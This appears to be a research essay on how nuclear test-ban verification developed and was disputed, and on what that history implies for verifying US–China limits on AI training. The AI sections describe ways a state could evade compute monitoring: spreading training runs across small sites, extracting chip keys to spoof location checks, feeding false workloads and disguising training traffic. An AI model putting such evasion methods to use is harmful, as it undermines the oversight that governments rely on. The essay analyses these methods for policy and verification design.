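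On 30 October 2025 Trump announced that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. A few days later Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that the tests under discussion would not involve nuclear explosions. In Geneva, DiNanno nevertheless cited Trump's announcement immediately before he accused China. This gave some plausibility to Lin's charge that the accusation was a pretext, but it does not show that the accusation was false.

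"An equal basis" could mean several things. If the United States did what it accuses Russia and China of doing, it would conduct very small tests that other countries could not detect, and those countries would then have the same reason to suspect the United States. A full-sized test in Nevada would go far beyond anything the US government has alleged. It would also give China a reason to test openly at higher yields, from which its designers could learn much more than from very small tests.

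In late 2025 Russia also threatened to resume testing. In August 2026 the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned that any resumption could set off reciprocal tests and an arms race (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). Kimball said in September that the Trump administration had taken no active steps towards an explosive test that year, but he believed it was still exploring its options. No state has openly carried out a nuclear test since North Korea did in September 2017.

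## Whether the doubts were accurate and whether they fulfilled themselves

There are now enough measurements to judge most of the experts' doubts about verifying a test ban. The table compares their main claims with later evidence. The experts could have been wrong about what instruments can do, what a cheater could hide, or what counts as adequate verification.

| Date | Claim | Who made it | Later finding | Where the error lay |
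|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Each year 100 to 500 events in the Soviet Union and China would stay unidentified | Romney | About zero by the early 1970s | Detection and identification |
| 1959 | First motion could not identify 90 percent of earthquakes | Romney and other American scientists | Correct | None |
| 1959 | A cavity weakens the signal up to 300-fold | Latter | About 70-fold at best | Evasion: a real effect, overstated fourfold |
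| 1963 | The United States needs seven inspections a year | Kennedy administration | Instruments later identified most of the events that inspectors would have visited | Adequacy standard, which no measurement could settle |
| 1980s | Soviet tests had probably exceeded 150 kilotons | Reagan administration | No major violation | Detection: analysts overestimated yields |
| 1999 | A cavity offers a simple way to cheat | Senator Kyl | Difficult, and credible only up to a few kilotons | Evasion |
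| 1999 | The United States could not detect every banned explosion | Senator Shelby | Still true | None, but the standard is disputed |
| 1999 | North Korea would test in secret | Opponents of the treaty | It announced its six known tests | Evasion: a misjudged motive |
| 2019 to 2026 | Russia and China have tested secretly at low yield | American officials | No public proof either way | Unknown |

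The doubters were least accurate about ordinary explosions of a few kilotons, where seismologists could most easily check their claims. They were right that a cavity muffles an explosion, but they exaggerated how much it does so and how easily a state could build such a cavity. They were also right that very small tests escape detection.

Romney's 1959 estimate depended on the number of earthquakes, the sensitivity of the network and the magnitude of an explosion of a given yield, and he was too pessimistic about all three. If each error had been equally likely to go either way, all three would still have been pessimistic one time in eight, so this is only weak evidence of bias. But Richards and Zavales find that government witnesses often gave Congress estimates that understated what monitoring could do.

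Optimists made large errors too. The Soviet delegation's final count of earthquakes was about a third of the right number, and the experts of 1958 greatly overstated how well first motion could identify earthquakes. The doubters' errors had more influence on American policy because American officials based their demands for inspections on them.

### Merton's definition

The sociologist Robert Merton of Columbia University coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948). He defined it as a false belief about a situation that leads people to act in ways that make the belief come true. In his example, depositors hear a rumour that a sound bank is insolvent and rush to withdraw their money, which causes the bank to fail. The prophet then cites the outcome as proof of having been right from the start, which Merton called "a reign of error".

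Merton noted that prophecies fulfil themselves only in human affairs, since predictions about Halley's comet do not change its orbit. The claim that a test ban cannot be verified is partly open to this effect. Senators' beliefs do not change how well rock carries seismic waves, but a monitoring system also needs stations, shared data and rights of inspection, which exist only if governments agree to them. Doubts about verification could therefore help fulfil themselves by discouraging that agreement.

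*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs 2011) sets a stricter test. The belief must cause the conduct rather than serve as an excuse for it, and it must be true that a different belief would have led to a different outcome. The outcome must also actually change, because people who only see what they expect to see are showing confirmation bias. At least some of those involved must mistake the result for independent evidence that the belief was right all along. Biggs also allows the original belief to be "arbitrary" instead of false when the situation had no definite state beforehand. This makes the test easier to apply to 1959, when no monitoring network existed and nobody could say for certain whether a ban was verifiable.

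To count as self-fulfilling, the test-ban doubts would therefore have to meet these conditions:

- When the experts said that a ban could not be verified, governments could in fact have built a system good enough for the standard of the time.
- Officials rejected a treaty, or the stations and data that would have come with it, because they believed the experts.
- As a result, a ban really did become impossible to verify.

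### The network that nobody built

The network of about 170 control posts that the Conference of Experts recommended in 1958 would have tested the doubts directly. In May 1960 the two sides were still planning its first phase. The United States wanted 21 posts in the Soviet Union, and the Soviet Union offered 15. A study sponsored by the Defense Department put the cost of the 21 posts at $1 billion to $5 billion, which horrified Secretary of State Christian Herter. The estimate turned out to include large American airfields in the Soviet Union and icebreakers to bring in supplies, and officials dropped it within weeks.

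Richards and Zavales think the finished network could have monitored explosions down to magnitude 3, which is about 35 tons by the National Research Council's formula for small explosions. Their estimate is plausible, because the 50 main seismic stations of today's network reach about magnitude 3.25 in North America, Europe and Asia. But it is untested because nobody built the network, and stations opened in the early 1960s would have started with paper records and without modern computers.

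The doubts about the network therefore met the first condition fairly well, at least for tests that nobody tried to hide. They met the second only in part. Romney's figures led the United States to ask for more inspections, but the governments also disagreed over when inspections should begin, and the U-2 affair and the Soviet tests of 1961 did further damage. The doubts did not meet the third condition, because the lack of a network did not make the pessimistic figures true. It only removed one way to disprove them, and other stations disproved them within about ten years.

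### Data that only a treaty would have supplied

Inspections and stations inside the Soviet Union would have reduced the uncertainty, but the United States needed Soviet agreement to get them. The lack of agreement also affected research. According to van der Vink and Paine, seismologists in the 1970s concentrated on P-waves because they thought they were unlikely to get stations inside the Soviet Union. Richards and Zavales write that Don Leet's "lonesome P" idea became a useful method only in the 1990s, after careful work on waves recorded fairly close to their source.

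The dispute over the 150-kiloton limit comes closest to Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy. Because the United States did not ratify the treaty, it didn't get the Soviet yield data it needed for accurate estimates, and officials then gave the uncertainty as a reason not to ratify. In June 1988 the Reagan administration told a House committee that seismic stations on Soviet soil, set up for comparison with its preferred cable method, "would serve no practical purpose". It also complained of having too little data to support the accuracy that seismologists claimed.

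Merton suggested a way to test whether a belief was fulfilling itself. American labour unions had excluded black workers on the grounds that they broke strikes, although exclusion left many of them with little other work. When some unions admitted black workers, strikebreaking by them almost disappeared in those industries. The 1988 data exchange was a similar test. Once American analysts had Soviet yields to calibrate their formulas, their estimates fell, and within two years the administration stopped calling violations "likely".

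The belief that the United States could not verify the limit precisely came true, and the country's own conduct prolonged this inability. The broader charge that the Soviet Union was cheating on a large scale did not come true, so it better fits Biggs's description of confirmation bias. Doubt was also not the only reason for the missing data. Carter had set the treaty aside because he wanted a comprehensive ban, and for most of the period the Soviet Union kept American instruments away from its test sites.

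Some of those involved also acted deliberately. Van der Vink and Paine cite White House officials who told *Scientific American* in 1988 that they hoped to create an appearance of progress and so take momentum away from supporters of a ban. An official who keeps a question open on purpose has not been fooled by a self-fulfilling prophecy, though a senator would have been if he heard only that the data were inadequate and took this for a fact about seismology.

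### A standard that could move

Better instruments do not settle an argument if the government raises its standard at the same time. The clearest example is the accuracy of yield estimates. In 1974 the Nixon administration accepted seismic estimates that were accurate to within a factor of two. It reasoned that monitors would notice repeated violations, and that a single unnoticed one would bring little military advantage. "A factor of two" then meant that 90 percent of estimates would fall within that range, while officials in the 1980s meant 95 percent. By the later convention, the accuracy accepted in 1974 was a factor of about 2.3, or 2.5 in van der Vink and Paine's rougher figure. In the 1980s seismologists could have reached a factor of about 1.5 by combining three kinds of wave, but the Reagan administration still considered seismic monitoring inadequate.

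Its officials argued for a stricter standard because Soviet warheads had become smaller since 1974, and most of those on long-range missiles now had yields of around 500 kilotons. Soviet designers would have learned more about a 500-kiloton warhead from a secret test of 300 to 450 kilotons than they would have about the larger warheads they had built before. This is a legitimate reason to reconsider a standard, but it doesn't explain why officials kept citing a level of accuracy that seismologists could improve on.

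People who wanted a ban also made the standard stricter. In August 1961 the American negotiator Arthur Dean offered to drop the threshold of magnitude 4.75 in return for more control posts or inspections. The Kennedy administration removed the threshold from its proposals in 1962, partly because it is hard to tell whether an event near the threshold is above or below it. Clinton chose a zero-yield ban in 1995. Each change made the proposed treaty more complete and harder to verify.

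Senator Shelby's argument did not have to be self-fulfilling, because no improvement in seismology could have met the standard he set. That standard was a choice, so it could not be false in the way a rumour about a bank can be.

Governments can also loosen a standard because they want an agreement. An essay from the New Paradigms Forum describes a struggle in the US State Department in 2003 and 2004 over who would write the verification paper for talks with North Korea. The verification bureau wanted measures that could find a hidden uranium programme, while the East Asia bureau feared that strong demands would prevent any agreement. The essay calls this a clash between "verifiability and negotiability". An official on either side could have described a political preference as a technical requirement.

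### How doubt paid for better seismology

In a footnote, Merton described the opposite of a self-fulfilling prophecy, a "suicidal prophecy" that changes people's behaviour and so fails to come true. The American doubts about seismology fit this description well. In 1959 they led the Berkner panel to recommend a large research budget, including $12 million in each of two years for research explosions. The government spent roughly as much on seismology as the panel had asked for. Barth writes that the Defense Department raised government funding for the field more than thirtyfold in the early 1960s. The money paid for the worldwide standard network, whose records let seismologists routinely compare surface waves with P-waves.

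The same research programme, Vela, produced evidence that evasion would not be easy. In September 1962 its managers planned a cavity for a 100-ton test. They expected the cavity to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that without starting to build it, although they had no need to work in secret. Budget problems may partly explain the delay, but it still suggested that hiding explosions 50 or 100 times as large would be difficult.

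Doubt about a treaty was only one reason for the spending. The United States also wanted to learn about Soviet weapons, and would have wanted to even without negotiations. Seismologists learned a great deal from the underground tests that followed the 1963 treaty, and Richards and Zavales point out that the main improvements came from monitoring these tests rather than from preparing for negotiations. A comprehensive ban in 1963 would have given seismologists stations in the Soviet Union but taken away most of the explosions they learned from. They could have replaced some of these with chemical explosions, but the failure to agree on a ban probably still sped up some of the research, although it held back the study of seismic waves close to their source.

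The doubts were refuted too late for the treaty they had helped prevent. The first large comparison of surface waves appeared only a month before the Moscow talks, and the 1971 study of Nevada that extended the method to smaller events was not released for several years.

### Monitoring in the late 1960s

Richards and Zavales claim that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the level the United States wanted in 1963. How accurate this claim is depends on the treaty being considered.

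Richards and Zavales's main evidence, the study of events of magnitude 4.5 and above, is good enough for a treaty with the old threshold of 4.75. But the treaty Kennedy wanted in 1963 had no threshold, and elsewhere they give magnitude 4 as the level the United States wanted at the time. The American estimates of 1962 imply that about 100 shallow Soviet earthquakes a year fell between magnitudes 4.0 and 4.5. The global network could not yet reliably separate these from explosions by comparing the two kinds of wave.

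The claim looks stronger when magnitudes are converted to kilotons. At the main Soviet test site, magnitude 4.5 corresponds to a little over 1 kiloton, close to the best that Romney had told Congress in 1963 to expect from the proposed system. But officials in the late 1960s had neither the conversion formula, which seismologists published in 1992, nor the study of events above magnitude 4.5, which appeared in 1983.

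The claim also applies only to tests that nobody tried to hide. A fully decoupled explosion of 10 kilotons would have had a magnitude of about 3.4 and gone unidentified. The best evidence that tests of that size would be hard to hide came later, beginning with the Soviet explosion in the Azgir cavity in 1976. An adviser in 1969 could reasonably have said that the United States could verify a ban on ordinary tests above a few kilotons, but not that it could verify a complete ban against a determined cheater.

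Even the more limited improvement did not lead to a limited ban. Biggs explains that economic historians who study bank failures consider a self-fulfilling panic plausible only if neither a bank's earlier finances nor an outside shock would have predicted its collapse. In the test-ban case, conditions other than the doubts predict the lack of a comprehensive ban after 1963 quite well. The Joint Chiefs had made their support for the 1963 treaty conditional on a vigorous underground testing programme, designers needed tests for new warheads, and the end of fallout had removed most of the public pressure for a ban.

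Later events also suggest that these conditions mattered more than instruments. In 1985 the Soviet Union stopped testing and offered to make the halt permanent if the United States joined it. The Reagan administration declined and opposed further limits on testing as contrary to the national interest. In September 1992, after the Soviet Union had broken up, Congress imposed a nine-month halt, allowed at most 15 further tests, and banned testing after 1996 unless another country continued. Monitoring had improved since 1985, but the larger changes were the end of the Cold War and weaker demand for new warheads.

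### What more accurate advice might have changed

More accurate figures had their best chance of changing the result in the spring of 1960. The United States demanded 20 inspections a year, a fifth of the inflated count of Soviet earthquakes above the threshold. With the later count of 40, the same rule gives 8. The Soviet Union formally offered three that July, so the two sides would have begun about where they stood at the end of 1962. In 1960, moreover, both had accepted a threshold, and Eisenhower was willing to halt smaller tests while research continued. The U-2 affair might still have wrecked the negotiations.

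By 1963 better seismology would have helped less. If officials had known how few events above magnitude 4.5 would stay unidentified, Kennedy could have defended three inspections for a treaty with a threshold, and Khrushchev had been willing to allow that many. But supporters of the comprehensive treaty could count on at most 57 senators, and the Joint Chiefs objected to any ban on tests too small to detect. According to Glenn Seaborg, whom Richards and Zavales cite, Kennedy also wanted more than the two-thirds majority required, so that the treaty would begin with strong support. Accurate advice might well have produced an agreement with Moscow, but the Senate probably would not have approved one without a threshold.

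In 1999 supporters of the comprehensive treaty were 19 votes short. If the monitoring network had already been complete and had performed as well as it does now, Garwin's case would have been easier to make, and some undecided Republicans might have listened. But the network still could not have met Shelby's standard, and most of the former defense secretaries' letter was about the reliability of American warheads, which seismometers cannot measure. The hurried schedule and the hostility to Clinton would not have changed either.

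Later events support this judgement. Péczeli and Goodwin write that participants in 1999 recognised the technical uncertainties and hoped time would remove them. Ten years later, after North Korea's first test had shown that the network worked, a bipartisan commission on American nuclear strategy agreed on 95 findings and recommendations but not on this treaty. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Proceedings December 2025* (2026) still describes an "ongoing debate" over whether to reconsider ratification.

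### How politics enters technical judgement

The two superpowers argued about verification long before they had any seismic data. SIPRI's *Verification* traces the dispute to 1946, when the United States proposed an international authority to control atomic energy. They disagreed then more about how control should relate to disarmament than about the amount of inspection. The United States wanted a working control system before a ban, while the Soviet Union wanted the ban first.

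In April 1958, Eisenhower wrote to Khrushchev that technical studies were "necessary preliminaries" to carrying out political decisions. Soviet officials took this to mean that the studies were a formality on the way to a test-ban treaty, while the Americans meant them to show whether a treaty was possible at all. Under the American interpretation, any new technical doubt could reopen the political question, as the HARDTACK II results did a few months later.

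The political scientist Nancy Gallagher has studied how governments decide what verification is enough. *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (Gallagher, 1990) covers the early negotiations, and her later book, *The Politics of Verification*, continues the history to the Clinton years. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article on lessons from arms control for AI, her central argument is that measurements limit what anyone can plausibly claim, because instruments have known detection limits and evasion has costs. Within those limits, she argues, political actors decide how much of the remaining risk to accept.

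Gallagher adds that both countries were divided internally. A leader who wants a treaty has to assemble a coalition at home while negotiating abroad, and concessions that please one audience may alienate the other. In 1963, Senator Humphrey thought the Senate would reject a treaty with three inspections, but Khrushchev refused to accept more than three. No number satisfied both, whatever seismologists might have learned about earthquakes. Gallagher concludes that the assumptions about verification dominant in American policy have made stable agreements harder to reach, and that the end of the Cold War left open how much verification is enough.

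In a later essay, *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019), Gallagher applies a similar argument to the general decline of arms control. She attributes the decline to choices about how to think about security, while many others attribute it to the end of the Cold War and to globalisation. One of these choices is the view that a country should maximise its power without accepting legal limits. Someone who holds that view will find few treaties worth the risk of being cheated, however good the monitoring.

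Barth finds that politics entered earlier, in how scientists handled the data. In 1959 the existing science did not settle which stations, magnitude scale or curve to use, so each delegation could make choices that suited its government without acting in bad faith. Later measurements fit this account, since they put the correct formula for Nevada about halfway between the two curves.

Van der Vink and Paine are harsher about the 1980s. They charge that officials misrepresented the uncertainty to delay a ban. They blame a conflict of interest, because the institutions that judged whether a treaty could be verified also opposed further limits on testing. The two accounts describe different periods and can both be right. In 1959 honest scientists could disagree because they had few explosions to study. The disagreement persisted in 1988 partly because the administration had turned down chances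 to collect data.

### The case for caution

Defenders of the early doubters can reply that advisers should be judged by the information they had. In January 1959 Romney had useful records of only a few underground explosions, old and poor statistics on Soviet earthquakes, and one accepted method of telling the two apart, which had just proved weaker than expected. Nobody had yet shown that surface waves would solve the problem. Barth considers the American delegation's worries genuine. Caution also seemed safer, since a treaty delayed a few years could still be signed, while a secret Soviet lead in weapons might be hard to reverse.

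The data from Nevada gave good reason to doubt the 1958 network, but weaker support for the conclusion that an underground ban was impossible to verify. In March 1959, the Berkner panel used the same data to propose improvements to the network. It recommended 100 seismometers at each station instead of 10, and estimated that unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart in earthquake regions could identify 98 percent of events as large as a one-kiloton explosion. That figure may have been optimistic, and the Soviet Union might have refused so many stations. But the proposals show that scientists who accepted the Nevada data could still regard verification as a problem of engineering and cost.

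The argument for safety also left out the disadvantages of having no treaty. Both countries went on testing underground for almost three decades, and in 1958 the Bethe panel had already warned that continued tests by both sides would quickly erode the American lead. An adviser who considered only the danger of Soviet cheating would recommend delay almost regardless of how good the instruments became.

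## The test-ban record in the debate over verifying AI agreements

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop tools for deliberately "pacing" the automation of AI research. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, they believed that the companies were close to fully automating this research and that doing so would be dangerous. If the United States and China agreed to slow down, each would want to know whether the other was complying. Writers on AI have looked to the history of nuclear verification for guidance, but they disagree about what lessons to draw from it.

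Most proposals would limit the computing used for training. To train a large AI model, a developer runs thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, usually in one data centre. The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China cap the size of training runs and check compliance by tracking chips.

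### What writers on AI take from nuclear history

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, made the early case for optimism. The study covers treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, US–Soviet missile limits and test bans. In each group, the strongest verification system had no known major failure and caught the few serious violations that came to light. Weaker earlier systems did fail, and Iraq nearly built a bomb despite inspections. Baker then considered the obstacles to checking AI chips, such as secrecy, cost and the lack of legal precedents, and found that some nuclear system had overcome an obstacle as bad as each of them. This finding assumes that engineers will develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing private data, and that governments will set up a limited system early that they can extend later.

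The test bans support this conclusion less well than the missile treaties do. The CTBT's monitoring network is the one test-ban system with a clean record, and it may have missed small tests. Baker also studied treaties that governments had concluded, which leaves out the comprehensive ban they failed to agree on in 1963. Leaving out failed negotiations tends to make the obstacles look more manageable.

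The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) believes that powerful AI built under current conditions would most likely kill everyone. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, written for MIRI, Scher and Thiergart (2024) conceded that many of the best verification tools did not exist yet, but argued that physical access could often substitute for them. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras in data centres almost immediately.

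The alternative is to check a chip's location remotely. Several servers at known places each send the chip a message and time its reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within a thousandth of a second means the chip is less than 150 kilometres from that server. A cheater can delay the reply but cannot speed it up. However, someone who extracts the chip's secret key can reply from another device while the chip works elsewhere, and current chips aren't designed to stop a well-equipped attacker from extracting the key.

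In April 2026 the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University brought together about 60 people for two days to study its data on arms control agreements. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored the verification provisions of 31 agreements from 0 to 100. START I, the 1991 US–Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, had the highest score, 59, and the Biological Weapons Convention scored 19. Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but politics better explained the exceptions. Wan and colleagues chose the weights behind the scores, so small differences mean little. For AI, they expect reporting rules to be much easier to agree on than deep access to models and training data.

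Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, used the same database to study who carries out inspections. Under treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95 percent of the time, while treaties with many members used inspectors from an organisation nearly half the time. They recommend a new organisation for AI that would continuously monitor power use, chip exports and cloud computing. Some inspections would start automatically after unusual activity, because states rarely accuse a country that a great power protects. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that no state has used its right to a "challenge inspection" under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

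An automatic trigger would also avoid the council vote that a CTBT inspection requires, but it would make false alarms more damaging. The CIA took more than two months to clear Russia over the 1997 event under the Kara Sea, and nobody has comparable experience in recognising harmless but unusual activity in data centres.

Some campaigners attribute limits on nuclear weapons largely to verification technology. Center for Humane Technology does so in *We need AI treaties*, and Amodo makes a similar claim in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The joint experiment of 1988 supports this view, since it helped the 150-kiloton treaty through the Senate. But seismology also improved greatly in the 1960s, and no comprehensive ban followed. *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), by Panda and James McKeon, concludes that the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political,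 both at home and abroad, which fits the test-ban record better.

### Daley's feedback loop

Daley uses the test-ban record to explain why better technology might not be enough. He imagines a fairly modest agreement in which the United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above a certain size and let the other monitor it. Both could keep developing AI, and the agreement would only protect them against surprise. They might both want that protection if neither expected a small lead to last. But if a lead could become permanent, the leading country would have little reason to take part.

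His first warning is that access that reassures one side also exposes the other side's secrets. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this problem to explain why arms control is so rare. The problem is worst where banned and permitted activities share a building. A missile silo is large, fixed and easy to recognise, but a fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A big cluster of AI chips is as visible as a silo, but its use is as ambiguous as a fermenter's. To confirm the size of a run, inspectors might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and details of the computation. They would also learn how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power and how a company organises its most valuable work. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) records that the United States has acted on this fear before,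 rejecting a proposal for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because of concerns about proprietary information.

Daley's second warning is that improving monitoring also makes spying easier. Software that detects an undeclared training run from power records and satellite images can use the same data to estimate when a laboratory will finish its next model. Since the other side can store the data, a government also has to consider what more advanced software might reveal from them years later.

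The third warning, which Daley takes from Nancy Gallagher's work, is that what counts as adequate verification is a political decision. Governments would have to decide how large an undeclared run they must be able to catch, how reliably, and how soon. Daley expects some objections to expose real defects and others to present political demands as engineering requirements in order to kill an agreement.

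These problems make one another worse. Fear of spying leads a government to restrict access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. The agreement's opponents in the other country use that doubt to demand a stricter standard. Meeting the standard requires more access, which increases the fear of spying. Advances in AI speed up the cycle because they help spies and cheaters as well as inspectors. Daley concludes that a technically better monitoring system can make agreement harder.

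The negotiations of 1963 fit this account fairly well, since Khrushchev feared spies and Kennedy had to satisfy a doubtful Senate. But seismologists largely avoided this cycle because their most important improvements didn't require access. Stations in Norway and Canada became better at recording Soviet explosions without revealing anything else about the Soviet Union. An AI agreement would probably depend more on access than a test ban does, because satellite images can show a data centre and its power lines but not what the chips are computing.

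The cycle can also be reversed. By 1990 the Soviet Union had agreed to let American inspectors and instruments into its test sites, which it had resisted for decades. Daley hopes to slow the cycle through "filterability", his term for designing monitoring to show whether a country is complying while revealing as little else as possible. The inspected country could check what the inspectors had collected and kept. Daley admits that it is still conjecture whether this can work against a hostile government.

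### A limit on large training runs

A limit on training runs raises the same questions as a test ban: what monitors can detect, what a cheater could hide and how much hidden activity would matter. Suppose that the limit is 10<sup>26</sup> operations, that each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, and that it draws 1.4 kilowatts including cooling and networking. In 100 days, one chip performs about 3.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, so a run at the limit needs

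10<sup>26</sup> / (3.5 × 10<sup>21</sup>) ≈ 29,000 chips

A developer with more time or more sites would need fewer chips in each place.

| How the developer carries out the run | Chips at each site | Power at each site |
|---|---|---|
| One site, 100 days | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
| One site, one year | 7,900 | 11 megawatts |
| Ten sites, one year | 790 | 1.1 megawatts |

The first row describes a large industrial installation that satellites could find and inspectors could visit. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that computing power is easier to monitor than data or algorithms because it takes up so much space and can be measured. The last row describes ten fairly ordinary server rooms. Spreading out a training run is like testing a bomb in a cavity, because it weakens the signal but burdens the cheater. The table leaves out that burden, which is mainly the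 time that distant sites spend exchanging results. MIRI expects better methods of distributed training to make this evasion easier.

Identifying what a data centre is doing is harder than finding it, just as identifying the cause of a seismic event is harder than detecting one. Most chips that run a finished AI model can also train a new one. Large training runs involve unusually heavy traffic between chips, so monitors could look for patterns in network activity and power use, much as seismologists compare surface waves with P-waves. But a programmer may be able to disguise training as ordinary use, while a nuclear tester has little control over which waves an explosion produces. MIRI acknowledges that such indirect methods are hard to make reliable against a determined cheater.

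Counting chips avoids some of this difficulty and has a different nuclear precedent. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that START, under which the two sides counted missiles and bombers, may be the closest existing treaty to what it proposes. Few companies can make advanced chips. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that the United States and China could confidently measure how many chips exist by auditing the major suppliers.

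That count would have to be very accurate. If a country had 3 million chips and inspectors could account for 99 percent of them, the missing 30,000 could complete a run at the limit in 100 days. China would be a particularly difficult case. Mahmood (2026) writes in *The AI accord leaves weapons out* that most of China's computing power comes from American chips that were smuggled in or that Chinese users reach remotely. A manufacturer's records would include the smuggled chips but not show where they are now, and their owners might not want to declare them.

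Deciding how large a hidden run would matter is harder still, because the answer changes over time. Once seismologists have measured the constants in *m* = *a* + *b* log *Y* for a test site, they can keep using them. A similar rough formula for AI might relate a model's capability *K* to the computing *C* used to train it:

*K* = *a* + *b* log *C*

In this formula, *a* rises whenever researchers find a more efficient way to train models, and it differs between companies. Suppose such advances halve the computing needed for a given capability every year. After three years, a developer could build an equally capable model with one-eighth of the computing, or about 3,600 chips for 100 days instead of 29,000. To keep catching models with that capability, governments would have to lower the limit to one-eighth of its original level, which would cover more harmless work. Developers can also improve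 a model's results without a new training run by letting it do more computing for each answer.

American analysts overestimated Soviet yields for years because they applied constants from Nevada to tests in Kazakhstan. Inspectors who assumed that a Chinese laboratory trained models exactly as efficiently as an American one could make a similar mistake, in either direction. Analysts corrected their error in 1988 with a few calibration experiments, but inspectors could not permanently correct theirs that way because training efficiency would keep changing.

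*Is a pause enforceable* suggests that every limit might also have a "breakdown point", the size below which training runs are too small to police. The CTBT's zero-yield limit is far below the yield its monitoring network can reliably detect, which let Senator Shelby object that some violations would go undetected. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* risks the same objection because it proposes restricting dangerous AI research as well as large training runs, and some of that research may need very few chips.

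### The sceptics

Supporters of a slowdown have set out the technical case against it. As AI Frontiers summarises it, China would accept only monitoring that protects its secrets, but the tools for this are not yet robust. A government that controls a data centre could feed the monitoring system false workloads, extract the secret keys from its chips or use a laser to change individual bits. Fixing these weaknesses might take years. The United States would therefore have to rely on tools that don't work yet or seek access that China will not grant.

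Another objection would remain even if the tools worked. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that arms control has relied on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, while AI has no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes before they happen. Researchers cannot yet read a model's inner workings well enough to provide conclusive evidence. This is a strong argument against a treaty that limits what AI models can do, but a weaker one against a limit on computing, which inspectors can measure, although such a limit controls capability only indirectly.

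AI Frontiers responds to the technical case by proposing "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies with read-only access to code, internal messages and records of computer use. This could work without new technology and would let inspectors check what researchers were doing as well as how many chips they were using. AI Frontiers argues that the loss of secrecy would be acceptable because both governments can already steal much of this information.

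The nuclear precedent for this is weaker than AI Frontiers suggests. AI Frontiers compares the plan to the inspections in which Americans and Russians counted each other's warheads, but those inspectors mostly made simple measurements and did not read weapon designers' notes or messages. American officials who helped write the CTBT's inspection rules limited access to protect secrets at their own sites. Governments might accept much more intrusion if AI frightened them enough, but they have not done so for nuclear weapons.

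Several recent sceptics worry less about the instruments than about the politics. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?* (2026), asks who would decide that the conditions for ending a pause had been met, and what would happen if only one side thought so. His question recalls 1959, when the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on whether the Geneva network was still good enough. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, accepts that large data centres and chip production are relatively easy to observe, and thinks some cooperation with China is possible, but objects to treating what governments can observe as what they would agree to.

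Institutions have made similar arguments. An article from the National University of Singapore argues that states are now far less willing to pay for meaningful verification of AI than they were for nuclear weapons, and that competition makes coordinated compliance "strategically irrational" for both the United States and China. Chatham House, a British think tank, thinks effective international governance may come only after a crisis.

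Mahmood adds that successful arms control has usually depended on rough equality between the parties, whereas American policymakers want to extend their lead in AI before negotiating. The test-ban record only partly supports this. The Soviet Union signed the 1963 treaty even though Khrushchev privately thought it was relatively weak, but that treaty allowed both sides to keep developing weapons through underground tests. A limit on AI training runs would restrict development, so the weaker side would have more reason to fear being kept behind permanently.

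### Joint trials before a treaty

Daley proposes that experts test verification tools together before governments fix their positions. Companies, government agencies and independent scientists would measure what each tool detects, what secrets it leaks and how quickly it gives warning. They would agree on which methods of cheating to test, disclose who paid for the work, and have others repeat the tests. His main precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts behind the CTBT's monitoring network. He admits that two decades would be too long for AI and that the work would need much shorter cycles, perhaps starting with separate national exercises or unofficial ones.

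There may be very little time to develop ways of verifying AI agreements. IFP reports that leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI research could be fully automated by 2028. Seismologists had decades to improve their methods, although some gains, such as the Vela programme's better earthquake records, came within a few years. AI researchers also have an advantage because they can build a test system from existing chips, whereas seismologists had to wait for earthquakes or nuclear explosions.

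Some of this work has begun on a small scale. Lawfare describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic. The participants inspected a piece of code together, then ran it on private data from more than one organisation without revealing the data to one another. IFP wants the US government and industry to build shared hardware for such tests, along with a data centre designed to be fully verifiable. It also recommends using the existing US–China talks on AI to prepare verification measures. The OpenMined demonstration shows that the idea can work between willing partners, but it provides little evidence about whether it would work with a government that controls the building and is trying to cheat.

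Other preparations could start without new technology. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examined 24 tools of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Independent researchers could fairly easily build a database of public information like the agency's. Confidential inventories of the hardware in each data centre would be more useful for enforcing a limit. Krawec rates them as much less feasible for now, because no international body can require companies to supply them.

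The test-ban record gives good reasons to hold trials early. In 1959 scientists met while their governments were already negotiating, and they split along national lines. The Group of Scientific Experts worked under less pressure, partly because it did not have to judge whether the monitoring was good enough for a treaty. In an AI trial, scientists could likewise measure how well a verification system performs and let governments decide whether that is good enough.

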